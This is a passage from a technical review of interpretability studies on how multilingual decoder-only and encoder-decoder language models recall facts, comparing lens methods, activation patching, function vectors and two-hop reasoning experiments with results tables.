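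| mT5 | cross-attention, with peaks at decoder layers 19 and 22 of 24; MLPs play a secondary role |

In this respect mT5 is closer to GPT-2 than to the other multilingual models. The late peaks also fit the knockout results, in which the subject starts to matter at about decoder layer 15, a few layers before the peaks.

An MLP could rank the answer first just by amplifying what attention had already added. To check this, Fierro and colleagues counted how often an MLP extracted the answer when no earlier attention sublayer had done so. This was common in most languages in XGLM and EuroLLM, but it doesn't prove that the MLPs recalled the fact. Several attention outputs could have raised the score of "Paris" without any ranking it first, as in the Colosseum example, and an MLP could then have amplified their sum.

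The MLPs might also turn a concept into a word in the right language. If attention supplies something close to an English or language-neutral version of the answer, English prompts would need less of this conversion. That would fit the greater role of attention in English, but it is a guess. mT5 also answers in many languages but relies less on decoder MLPs, so it would have to do any such conversion elsewhere, perhaps in the encoder or in cross-attention.

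The extraction rates varied considerably between languages, and some were low. Fierro and colleagues think that the strict top-1 criterion may be responsible, or that weaker mechanisms also contribute. The vocabulary could also lower the rates, because a multilingual model has words for Paris in several scripts. If an attention output ranks the Russian name first for an English prompt, it does not count as an extraction, even though the city is right. Low rates are therefore poor evidence that the model finds the answer in some other way. At least for English, the peaks agree with patching experiments on when the last token's state contains the answer.

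In mT5, the decoder's own state affects the output of cross-attention only through the attention weights, so when "Paris" appears in that output, no decoder MLP can have added it. Either the encoder had already written "Paris" into its states, or it supplied a description of France that the value and output matrices turned into "Paris". The second is a serious possibility because heads in GPT-2 appear to contain such mappings.

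### Reading the encoder through the decoder

To read encoder states layer by layer, Langedijk and colleagues used the decoder itself as the lens. In their method, DecoderLens, the encoder stops after layer i, and the decoder receives the resulting states in place of the finished ones:

output for layer i = Decoder( norm( encoder states after layer i ) )

Every decoder layer then reads layer i of the encoder. With i = 24 in a 24-layer encoder, this is the normal model. The method needs no extra training and gives complete phrases instead of single tokens. But it replaces the states of all input tokens at once, so it cannot show which token holds the answer.

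Langedijk and colleagues asked Flan-T5 "What is the capital of X?" for all 193 member states of the United Nations. They tested three sizes, with 0.78, 3 and 11.3 billion parameters, each with 24 encoder layers. The 3-billion-parameter version gave these outputs for Colombia:

| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | What |
| 3 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
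| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

The right answer appears at layer 12, disappears for at least three of the layers shown and returns at the top. Information about Bogotá probably stayed in the states in some form while the decoder's ability to use it varied, since it seems unlikely that the encoder retrieved the capital, lost it and retrieved it again. A wrong output at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing there.

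With normal capitalization, some middle layers gave more correct answers across all countries than the top layer did in all three models. When the whole prompt was in lowercase, the top layer was always best. The tokenizer split 188 of the 193 country names into several pieces in lowercase, compared with 87 in normal spelling. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the encoder has to assemble a name from its pieces before it can retrieve the capital city. Early attention may play a similar role in decoder-only models, which may have to combine "Angela" and "Merkel" first.

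The middle layers may have an advantage because later encoder layers overwrite some of the facts, which the architecture allows. The scoring might also explain part of the advantage. A correct answer had to match the full name of the city, and the top layer's "bogota" has neither a capital letter nor an accent. If the matching required exact capitals and accents, some apparent errors at the top layer may have been correct answers spelled differently.

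### What the decoder may add

DecoderLens gives the decoder states from earlier encoder layers, although the decoder was trained to read only final encoder states. An earlier layer may represent the same information differently, and Langedijk and colleagues attribute many of the empty or unrelated outputs from early layers to this difference. The first layer that yields correct answers is therefore the first whose states this decoder can use, but the relevant information may already have been present in earlier layers.

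A correct answer can also mislead, because the decoder could supply "Bogotá" from its own parameters even if layer 12 of the encoder only identifies the country and the question. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes the same problem in methods where one language model puts another's internal states into words. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge more than that of the model under study.

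A simpler task gives some idea of how much a decoder can add. Langedijk and colleagues trained a small encoder-decoder, with six layers on each side, to find values that make a logical formula true. When they gave the decoder random noise, it still wrote variables and truth values in the correct order. Only 242 well-formed outputs are possible, and on average 29% of them solve a given formula. The decoder did no better than that when it was given the embeddings or the output of either of the first two encoder layers, so its occasional correct answers in those cases are not evidence about the encoder.

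The later layers provide better evidence for the method. Given the layer 3 states, the decoder could already solve formulas that only list which variables are true and which are false. But for a formula that required exactly one of "not a" and "not d" to hold, it set both variables to false, as if these were two separate requirements. Given the layer 4 states, it solved this formula correctly. The decoder was the same each time, so the change must come from the encoder states, and the error at layer 3 makes sense as an intermediate step. Questions about capitals have no comparable chance level, and an answer like "Bogotá" has no obvious partly solved form.

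One could separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's by teaching Flan-T5 the capital of an invented country while training only the encoder. If DecoderLens then gave the right city at layer 12, the new fact could not be stored in the decoder's parameters. This would show that an encoder can retrieve a capital by the middle of its stack, but not that it does so for facts learned in ordinary training.

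Even if the encoder state contains the answer, the model may not get it from there. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) makes this point about methods such as J-Lens, whose developers also swapped one concept for another inside the model and observed the effect. The same check would help with DecoderLens. Suppose a researcher copied the layer-12 state of "Colombia" into a normal run about Peru and then ran the remaining encoder layers. A change in the output from "Lima" to "Bogotá" would show that the later computation uses that state, although the fact could still come from later layers or from the decoder.

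### Two decoders for one speech encoder

Speech recognition offers an unusually direct test of how much the output of such a lens depends on the decoder. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) compares Whisper-large-v3 with Qwen2-Audio. Whisper has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers joined by cross-attention, as in mT5. According to the paper, Qwen2-Audio connects the same encoder, with its parameters frozen, to a decoder-only language model. The encoder's output enters the language model as extra input tokens, whose states then change from layer to layer.

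The researchers read intermediate encoder layers in both models with a method they call Encoder Lens, which works like DecoderLens. They used 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese:

| Encoder layers | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 | mostly empty output or punctuation | stock phrases unrelated to the recording |
| About 20 to 27 | sometimes a fluent sentence that starts like the recording | often still stock phrases |
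| 27 to 30 | frequent repetition loops, in about 60% of recordings | increasingly correct |
| 31 and 32 | correct transcription | correct transcription |

One of the stock phrases was "Kids are talking by the door". Qwen2-Audio produced it at some layer for 390 of the 400 recordings, including Chinese ones, so it cannot have come from the audio. Glazer and colleagues think it is a memorized sentence from a dataset of emotional speech. Whisper's decoder more often completed a sentence with something plausible. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", it produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" at layer 26.

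If the encoders are identical, these differences must come from the decoders. At layer 30, Qwen2-Audio's decoder could usually transcribe the speech while Whisper's often repeated itself, so the words were already in the states and Whisper's decoder failed to use them. Even if the encoders differ somewhat, the stock phrases show that a decoder can supply content missing from the encoder's states. Flan-T5's decoder could supply the name of a capital in the same way.

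The depth at which such a lens starts to work also varies between versions of Whisper. In an example from Whisper-medium, which has 24 encoder layers, Langedijk and colleagues got most of the correct sentence from layer 15 onward. In Whisper-large-v3, the lens did not work until the last two of 32 layers. Recognition is unlikely to happen so much later in the larger model. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in how well each decoder handles unfinished states.

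Glazer and colleagues also applied the logit lens to both decoders, using 100 recordings in each of six languages. In both models, the average probability of the final word stayed low until about layer 20 and then rose sharply. Whisper tended to settle on its final word somewhat earlier, but Qwen2-Audio usually gave that word a higher probability. A decoder that reads fixed encoder states can thus need about as many layers to settle on a word as one whose source states change with depth. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this difference. The lens was obviously misleading at Whisper's first decoder layer, where the top word had a probability of 1 before confidence dropped sharply in the following layers.

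Transcription is closer to copying an answer from a text than to recalling a stored fact, because the words are in the recording. These results are therefore mainly useful for testing the lenses, and provide little evidence about where an encoder-decoder retrieves "Paris".

Two of the experiments come a little closer to testing stored knowledge. Glazer and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a hidden state, to tell which of two categories a spoken word belonged to, such as countries or clothing. At the last encoder layer, the probes averaged 85.6% correct, where chance is 50%. We would expect this if the encoder added some meaning to the sounds, as GPT-2 does when it enriches a subject. But country names also share sounds, such as the ending "-ia", and a probe could use those.

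The other experiment used 700 sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of the expected "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases. Replacing parts of the encoder's computation with values from a recording of white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of these, and doing the same in the decoder restored it in 126. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder contributes expectations about language as well as sound. However, they tried many components, and disturbing almost any of them might change the output when two similar words are almost equally likely. The result suggests that learned associations can influence an encoder's states before the decoder begins, but preferring "rice" after "white" is a much weaker kind of knowledge than knowing the name of a country's capital.

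## Transplanting the last token's state between prompts

The logit lens and DecoderLens show which words a state resembles or can produce, but not what the model would do with that state in another context. Fierro and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They copied the last token's state from a run on one prompt into a run on a different prompt and checked which answer the model gave. Causal tracing also copies states between runs, but both runs use the same prompt. The experiment produced the clearest difference so far between mT5 and the two decoder-only models.

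### Four possible answers

Take "The capital of France is" as the donor prompt and "The language spoken in Germany is" as the receiving prompt. At a chosen layer l, the researcher sets

last token's state in the receiving run, layer l = last token's state in the donor run, layer l

and lets the remaining layers continue. Those layers can still read "language" and "Germany", because only the last token's state has changed. In mT5, the encoder states also still come from the receiving prompt. Each of four answers would reveal something different:

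| Output | What it reveals about the copied state |
|---|---|
| Paris | It already contains the donor's answer, or everything needed to produce it |
| Berlin | It contains the relation (capital of), but not yet the subject or the answer |
| French | It contains the subject (France), but not the relation |
| German | It contains nothing that affects the answer, or later layers have overwritten it |

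Fierro and colleagues sampled 1,000 such pairs in English. As they moved the patch to higher layers, answers like "Berlin" appeared first, and then answers like "Paris" replaced them. The change to "Paris" came at the layers where extraction events peak in English. This supports the logit lens results. If the model had computed "Paris" much earlier in a form that the vocabulary matrix cannot read, patches from earlier layers would already have produced "Paris".

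In mT5, the state contained the relation but not yet the answer in decoder layers 15 to 21. After the patch, the decoder could produce Germany's capital even though the encoder had processed a question about Germany's language. The encoder states therefore contain more than the answer to that question, but, as with causal tracing, it remains open whether they contain the capital or only identify the country.

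### Changing the language too

The other two experiments always used an English donor and a receiving prompt in one of ten other languages. In one, the prompts shared the relation, and in the other they shared the subject:

| Shared part | Donor | Receiving prompt | Informative outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es ("The capital of Germany is") | "Berlin", in English spelling, or "París" |
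| Subject | France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es ("The official language of France is") | "París" or "French" |

Fierro and colleagues counted such an output only if the word differs between the two languages, which excludes names like "Asia". Each percentage below is the share of pairs in which a given kind of answer appeared, presumably at one or more layers.

When the prompts share the relation, an output of "Berlin" means that the transplanted state already contains the output language but not the answer, since the subject still comes from the receiving prompt. An output of "París" would mean that the state contains the answer but that the language comes from elsewhere. In the English–Russian pairs, answers like "Berlin" appeared in 63.5% of cases in EuroLLM, 51.4% in XGLM and 36.1% in mT5, while answers like "París" appeared in 4.6%, 2.2% and 1.1%. In all three models,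 the output language usually reaches the last token before the answer does. The model can also use an English state to extract a fact about "Alemania", so it seems to represent the subject in a way that does not depend much on the prompt's language.

The architectures differ when only the subject is the same. "París" now means that the state contains the relation but not yet the language:

| Receiving language | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
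|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 64.8% (140 of 216) | 61.7% (256 of 415) | 6.3% (12 of 191) |
| Korean | 41.3% (19 of 46) | 71.4% (70 of 98) | 2.4% (4 of 165) |
| Arabic | 40.1% (85 of 212) | 52.8% (206 of 390) | 1.9% (3 of 159) |
| Turkish | 36.4% (28 of 77) | 56.9% (58 of 102) | 2.9% (6 of 207) |
| Spanish | 18.0% (51 of 284) | 41.7% (150 of 360) | 0.8% (2 of 253) |
| Ukrainian | 17.1% (6 of 35) | 66.0% (229 of 347) | 3.7% (5 of 136) |
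| Vietnamese | 9.1% (30 of 329) | 3.9% (4 of 102) | 1.0% (2 of 207) |

Vietnamese fits the pattern poorly. It was not among EuroLLM's intended training languages, which might explain EuroLLM's low figure, but it was among XGLM's, and XGLM reached only 9.1%. XGLM's result for Ukrainian is also weak, because it rests on 35 pairs and the opposite combination, the language without the relation, appeared equally often. EuroLLM had only 19 usable pairs for Hebrew and one for Japanese, and none showed the effect. Even so, mT5 had the lowest figure in every row, and its three additional languages (Hebrew, Persian and Japanese) gave at most 3.6%.

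A possible objection is that patching just works badly in mT5. The counts for the six languages with enough correct facts in all three models allow a check. Pooling them gives the following shares:

| Shared part and output | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation shared: the receiving prompt's answer, in English ("Berlin") | 31% | 45% | 28% |
| Subject shared: the donor's relation, in the receiving language ("París") | 29% | 53% | 3% |
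| Subject shared: the receiving prompt's relation, in English ("French") | 5% | 4% | 9% |

When the prompts had the same relation, patches worked almost as often in mT5 as in XGLM, so a general failure of patching in mT5 cannot explain the 3%.

The last row shows that, in mT5, the language arrived without the relation more often than the relation arrived without the language. This was true in all ten languages. Fierro and colleagues treat both outcomes as rare and conclude that the two reach mT5's last token at around the same time, the relation in layers 15 to 21 and the language in layers 15 to 19. The counts could mean that the language arrives slightly earlier, the reverse of the order in the decoder-only models. But later decoder layers might also have replaced the donor's relation with the one in the encoder states while keeping the donor's language.

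In XGLM and EuroLLM, when the two prompts shared a relation, patches in the middle layers did little to lower the probability of the receiving prompt's correct answer. For some languages they even raised it, perhaps because the English prompt produced a better representation of the relation. In mT5, the same kind of patch lowered the probability throughout. For example, a state for "capital of" from an English prompt did not help mT5 answer in Spanish when it was asked about a capital in Spanish. This may be because mT5 entangles relation and language, so that a patch cannot transfer one without the other. Fierro and colleagues leave this question open.

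### The last token as a function vector

So before the answer appears, the last token's state seems to contain an operation, such as "give the capital, in English", which later layers apply to the subject in the prompt. Fierro and colleagues call this a function vector.

The term "function vector" comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), where it has a narrower meaning. That paper used prompts with several worked examples of a task to find the attention heads that contributed most to the right answer, then averaged each head's output over many prompts and summed the averages. Adding the resulting vector to a hidden state in another prompt can trigger the task. Fierro and colleagues apply the term to the last token's entire state, because that state triggers the same operation in different contexts. The state can also contain other information, so the term describes its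 effect rather than everything in it.

An earlier study in English, *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024), supports this reading for decoder-only models. The researchers traced the effects of the subject and the relation separately in Mistral 7B Instruct. In layers 4 to 15, the relation affected the last token's states but the subject did not. From layer 16 on, both did. The researchers then copied the last token's states from one prompt into another, in all layers up to a chosen one. When the first prompt asked for a country's capital, copying up to a layer between 9 and 17 made the model name the capital of the second prompt's country in 88.3% of cases. Copying up to a layer between 18 and 32 made it give the first prompt's answer in 94.1% of cases.

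Wang and colleagues also inserted the relation states into prompts that contained only a subject, such as "Given France,". For most relations, the model answered about as accurately as with the full question. This is good evidence that the states alone can specify the relation being asked about. The template used to extract them, "Given <subject>, the <relation> of this one is", puts the relation close to the last token, which may help the relation arrive early.

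Function vectors do not always separate the operation from the language. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted vectors for "give the opposite" from different kinds of prompts and added them to a Llama 3.1 70B run on the word "salty". A vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French examples mainly raised the probability of the first tokens of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice questions raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points. The language effect was substantial in the larger models and negligible in the smaller ones.

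Opiełka and colleagues found attention heads that represent relations in much the same way across formats, but vectors from these heads usually had a smaller effect on the output. By contrast, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found that in three decoder-only models, a vector for translating from English into one language also improved the ranks of correct words in other target languages. The separation between relation and language in XGLM and EuroLLM is therefore probably a matter of degree and may depend on the task and the model.

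### Other decoder-only models, other orders

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of patch for word translation in Llama 2 7B. In one example, the donor prompt asks for the Italian word for "book" and the receiving prompt asks for the Chinese word for "lemon". Patches in layers 0 to 11 leave the answer as the Chinese word for "lemon". Patches in layers 12 to 16 change it to "limone", Italian for "lemon", and patches in later layers change it to "libro", Italian for "book". The last token's state therefore picks up the output language in earlier layers than it picks up the concept.

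Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the operation in this task is translating into Italian. The last token gets the operation first and the word to apply it to later, much as it gets "capital of" before the answer in factual recall. In both studies, the output language also arrives before the answer.

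Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested which patching effects depend on content by comparing patches from the same sentence with patches from unrelated sentences. In Gemma 3 4B, patches from prompts with English as the target language began to switch the output to English at about layer 16 of 34, and patches from unrelated sentences did this just as well as patches from the same sentence. Content began to transfer at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy was 22% when a state from the same question was patched in at layer 16 and 71% when it was patched in at layer 17, while a state from another question left accuracy near chance.

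Switching to a particular language other than English mostly required patches in layers 22 to 24 and succeeded less often. Patching the best layer switched 44% of outputs for Khmer and Chinese, but only 12% for the closely related Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths, with English first, content one layer later and the specific target language last.

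This matters for the factual-recall experiments because all the donor prompts in the cross-language comparisons were in English. The apparent arrival of the output language might therefore be the arrival of a general preference for English. The translation prompts also end with the name of the target language, whereas a factual prompt never names its language. Patching from Russian into English would show whether other languages arrive at the same stage. Patching from an unrelated English prompt would also help, because if a state from any English prompt changes "París" to "Paris", the change does not depend on the relation.

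In another account, the model finds the answer before it chooses the language. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3.2 3B. When the model answered Japanese prompts correctly, the English answer ranked first on average at layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. The relation word came earlier, ranking first at layer 16 for 43% of English prompts and 33% of non-English prompts. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the fact in English and then translates it.

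An intervention is evidence for the late translation step. Adding a vector at layer 21 that represents the difference between translation and recall prompts increased the share of correct English answers that the model translated correctly, from 39.6% to 67.7%.

If only such a late step set the output language, transplanting an English state that already contained "Paris" into a Spanish prompt should often produce "París". This rarely happened in any of the models Fierro and colleagues tested, and the highest rate was 8.7%, for XGLM and Arabic. Both accounts could still be partly right. The last token may receive the output language before it retrieves the answer, and the answer may first appear in a form close to English that later layers convert. The models also differ in their training data, with English making up a larger share of Llama's than of XGLM's or EuroLLM's.

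Several decoder-only models therefore show separate stages, although the order varies with the task. No later work appears to have repeated the experiment on another encoder-decoder model, so the evidence that relation and language arrive together in this architecture comes from mT5 alone.

### Does the fixed source explain the difference?

Fierro and colleagues attribute the contrast to mT5's encoder states being fixed, so its decoder does not need to read them in stages. A decoder-only model, they argue, learns to read each item into the last token when that item is most salient.

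mT5's decoder does seem to read something early, however. Early patches lowered the probability of the correct answer, which they should hardly do if the last token had contained nothing specific to the prompt at that point. The early peak in mT5's knockout curve for tokens outside the subject points the same way. EuroLLM's curve has a similar shape, so the knockouts do not show the contrast that appears in the patching results.

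Repeated reading could reconcile these results. If mT5's last token has read "capital" by decoder layer 8 and a researcher copies its state into the run about Germany's language, decoder layers 9 to 24 can all still read "language" from the unchanged encoder states. If one of them does, it may replace the copied relation, and the model answers "German", as it would have without the patch. A patch therefore shows when later layers no longer replace the information, which can be much later than when it first arrived.

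In a decoder-only model, later layers can also attend to the word "language", but its state has changed by then and may no longer contain the relation in a form they use. The fixed source might therefore explain the contrast by letting mT5 reread the relation in late layers, rather than by delaying the first reading. To test this, researchers could copy the state at layer 8 and then block cross-attention to everything except "Germany" in the remaining layers. If the answer became "Berlin", the relation must have been in the copied state.

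Another possible explanation is that the encoder combines the relation and the language before the decoder begins. The last token would then receive both through a single cross-attention read, however many layers it had available, and the cause would be the encoder's processing rather than the decoder's timing. Replacing the encoder states of only the relation words with those from a prompt in another language could help test this. A change in the output language would show that those states carry the language along with the relation.

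The idea that decoder-only models read information when it is most salient also needs independent evidence. None of these studies measured the layer at which the relation or the language is easiest to read from the prompt. Without that measurement, the explanation can fit almost any order in which the model reads them.

Hochman and colleagues found that the subject's state on average needed no further changes after the early layers. If decoder-only models still read the subject much later, as the knockouts suggest, the delay is not simply due to its information being unavailable earlier. But the experiments show only that later layers can use an early state, and early layers might not be able to. The knockout studies also used different models.

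One could extend this test by freezing the states of all earlier prompt tokens after one layer. The last token of a decoder-only model would then read the same states at every later layer, much as in mT5. If relation and language still arrived in stages, the stages would not require the states to change. But training with changing states could still have created the stages, so this experiment cannot replace comparing separately trained models.

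The models also differ in size, training task, training data and test prompts. mT5 has only 24 decoder layers, and the relation, the language and the answer all arrive between about layers 15 and 22. If the relation arrived first by only one layer, as the English default does in Qian and Scherrer's models, the gap would be easy to miss.

The difference in prompt endings seems especially important. The decoder-only prompts end in a word such as "is" or "es", which indicates the language, and an ending such as "was born in" also indicates part of the relation. mT5's sentinel indicates neither. In a decoder-only model, the last token may therefore carry information about the relation before it attends to any other token, which could by itself put the relation ahead of the language. But it also starts with a clue to the language, so it is hard to predict in which direction this difference would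 shift the result.

### A matched pair

A better comparison would use two models with similar knowledge and training but different architectures. Gemma 2 and T5Gemma are a promising pair. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) made T5Gemma by copying the parameters of Google's decoder-only Gemma 2 into both an encoder and a decoder, then continuing the training. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 76.6 on TriviaQA, and T5Gemma with 9 billion in each half scored 75.2, so the two seem to have similar factual knowledge. The smaller pair is less suitable because its scores, 60.1 and 51.2, are further apart.

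The encoder-decoder also comes in two versions, one trained to continue a text from its first half and the other trained on a mixture of tasks that includes filling gaps. Comparing them would show how much the training task matters when the architecture stays the same.

The main drawback is that T5Gemma was initialized from Gemma, so it could have kept Gemma's way of reading in stages even though its own architecture does not require it. In the 9-billion pair, even the cross-attention started from Gemma's self-attention parameters. The version with a 9-billion-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter decoder started with random cross-attention, but the rest of its decoder still came from Gemma.

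RedLLM and DecLLM avoid this problem because Zhang and colleagues trained both from scratch on the same texts. At the largest size, though, DecLLM has 32 layers, while RedLLM has 14 in its encoder and 14 in its decoder. RedLLM was also trained on half as many target tokens, and it performed poorly before instruction tuning, so the tuned versions are a better choice. The training texts are mostly English, so an experiment might have to replace the output language with another property, such as whether the answer is in capital letters.

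T5Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are a multilingual alternative. Merged attention would not interfere with the patch, which replaces a complete state rather than the output of one attention sublayer. But Zhang and colleagues report a gap between the models on TriviaQA, so researchers would have to restrict the test to facts that both can state correctly.

Whichever pair they choose, they could run it as follows:

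1. Select facts that both models answer correctly in both languages, using only sentences that end with the answer.
2. Give both models the same last token. The encoder could receive "El idioma oficial de Francia" and the decoder "es", while the decoder-only model receives the whole sentence.
3. Patch every layer in both directions between the languages, and include donors about unrelated facts as a control.
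4. Repeat the patches while blocking later attention to everything except the subject, to prevent the model from rereading the relation.

Instead of counting mixed answers, they could then calculate a gap for each pair of prompts:

gap = (layer where the language switches − layer where the relation switches) / L

The first term is the lowest layer at which a patch makes the answer follow the donor's language, the second is the lowest layer at which a patch makes it follow the donor's relation, and L is the number of layers in the last token's stack. If the language switches at layer 24 and the relation at layer 16 of a 40-layer model, the gap is 0.2. A gap near zero means both switch at about the same layer, and a negative gap means the language switches at a lower layer than the relation.

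The explanation by Fierro and colleagues predicts a positive gap in Gemma and a gap near zero in both versions of T5Gemma. If only the version trained on gap-filling had a gap near zero, the training task would be the more likely cause. A positive gap in all three models would mean either that mT5's result has little to do with its architecture or that T5Gemma inherited its stages from Gemma. Testing RedLLM could help decide between these two possibilities, since it inherited nothing from a decoder-only model.

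A clear difference between Gemma and T5Gemma could come from either the fixed source or the encoder's two-way attention. Telling these apart would require a third model, a T5Gemma with layer-by-layer links between encoder and decoder. If this model's gap were positive and the ordinary T5Gemma's were near zero, the fixed source would be the best remaining explanation.

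## Two-step facts as a test of layer timing

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song "Imagine" to John Lennon, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call each step a hop, and they call the unstated middle term, Lennon, the bridge entity. Two-step prompts like this depend more on the order of layers than one-step prompts like "The capital of France is" do.

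In a decoder-only model, a layer can use only what lower layers have produced, and each layer has its own parameters. Suppose a 32-layer model can look up facts about people only in the MLPs of layers 5 to 15. If the state of "Imagine" comes to represent Lennon after layer 9, six layers can still look up his spouse. If this happens after layer 14, only layer 15 can. If it happens after layer 16, none of the remaining 16 layers can. The model can still complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because Lennon's name then enters at the bottom of the stack. The same is true if the model first writes "John Lennon" as part of its answer.

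### Copying late states into earlier layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for such failures in six decoder-only models. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata. A model might complete some of these without using Lennon, for instance because texts about the song often mention Yoko Ono. So for each model, they removed the prompts it still completed correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). From the rest, they took 172 to 656 prompts that each model completed correctly, and 202 to 595 that it completed incorrectly even though it could recall each fact separately.

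They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it. The second prompt lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, and the copied state replaces the placeholder's. If the model then describes John Lennon, the state counts as containing Lennon. This criterion is generous because one success among several attempts is enough.

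The table shows the average layers at which the bridge entity first became readable at the end of the subject ("Imagine") and the answer first became readable at the last token. The last column gives the results of the back-patching experiment described below.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, solved prompts | Bridge entity, failed prompts | Answer, solved prompts | Failed prompts repaired, patching the subject / the last token |
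|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% / 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% / 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% / 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, as expected if the model takes the two steps in order. These averages leave out many prompts, since the bridge entity became readable at the subject in only 41% to 78% of cases. If prompts fail because the bridge entity appears too late, it should appear later in the failed prompts. It clearly did in both LLaMA 3 models and Pythia 12B. In LLaMA 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers, and in the other two models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failed prompts.

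To test the explanation, Biran and colleagues ran each failed prompt once, saved a token's state from a higher layer, and inserted it at a lower layer of the same token in a second run. In the 32-layer example, moving the state of "Imagine" from layer 16 to layer 4 lets layers 5 to 15 process the information about Lennon. This method, called back-patching, corrected the answers to between 32% and 66% of the failed prompts.

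A prompt counted as repaired if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some repairs may be due to chance. A control that made the same number of unrelated changes to the state would help show how often this happens. Patching the last token worked slightly better than patching the subject in all four LLaMA models, so the difficulty may often lie in the second step rather than the first.

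### Back attention

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a different pattern in the errors. They used prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold and the bridge entity is Maria. On 568 prompts where all three entities are people, LLaMA 2 7B gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity 42.4%.

Because of the causal mask, the state of "mother" is the same here as in "Mozart's mother is", so its upper layers prepare "Maria" as the next word. In failed prompts, the last token draws strongly on that state at around layer 28. The few remaining layers can still raise the score of "Leopold", but "Maria" gains more. Yu and colleagues therefore agree with Biran and colleagues that the first fact arrives late, but add that it also competes with the answer.

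Their remedy, back attention, gives a low layer access to states from higher layers. The model first processes the prompt normally and keeps its states. A low layer then computes

Q = h_low · W_q

K = h_high · W_k

V = h_high · W_v

Here h_low contains the states entering the low layer, h_high contains the saved states from higher layers, and the W's are new learned matrices. The model combines Q, K and V using the usual attention formula, adds the result to the input of the low layer, and repeats the computation from there.

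Yu and colleagues inserted back attention into layer 6 of four trained models and fine-tuned it. On the two-hop prompts from Biran and colleagues, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.5% to 37.0% in Llama 3.2 3B, and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. For the Mozart prompt, the last token's back attention drew mainly on the states of "mother" in layers 27 to 30, as intended.

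These comparisons use the original models as the baseline, so part of the gain could come from training on the task. In a smaller experiment with a fairer baseline, Yu and colleagues trained three small models from scratch to add two or three numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8%, a two-layer model 92.5% and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%. Running one layer twice worked about as well as having two layers, at least for arithmetic.

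Cross-attention in an encoder-decoder also lets early layers read finished states, but the two mechanisms differ in several ways:

| | Cross-attention in mT5 | Back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the query | a decoder token | a token in the same stack |
| States it reads | the encoder's final states | states from layer 6 and every layer above it |
| Layers that read them | all 24 decoder layers | one |
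| Layers that process the result | the decoder, with its own parameters | the same layers that produced the states |
| Computation | one pass through each stack | two passes through one stack |

For two-step facts, the most important difference is which layers process the result of the first step. If mT5's encoder reaches Lennon only at layer 24, the first decoder layer can still read that result. But the decoder can get from Lennon to Yoko Ono only if its own parameters contain the fact linking them. If only encoder layers 5 to 15 contain it, the model fails in the same way as the decoder-only model. Back attention avoids this problem because its second pass goes through most of the same layers, but it nearly doubles the computation on the prompt.

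### When the answer appears first

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models generally work through the steps in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using two-, three- and four-hop questions for which the model answered both the full question and every single step correctly. The table compares the average layer at which the first bridge entity became readable at the subject with the layer at which the final answer became readable at the last token.

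| Hops | GPT-J: bridge entity | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: bridge entity | Llama 3: answer | Llama 3: questions with the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

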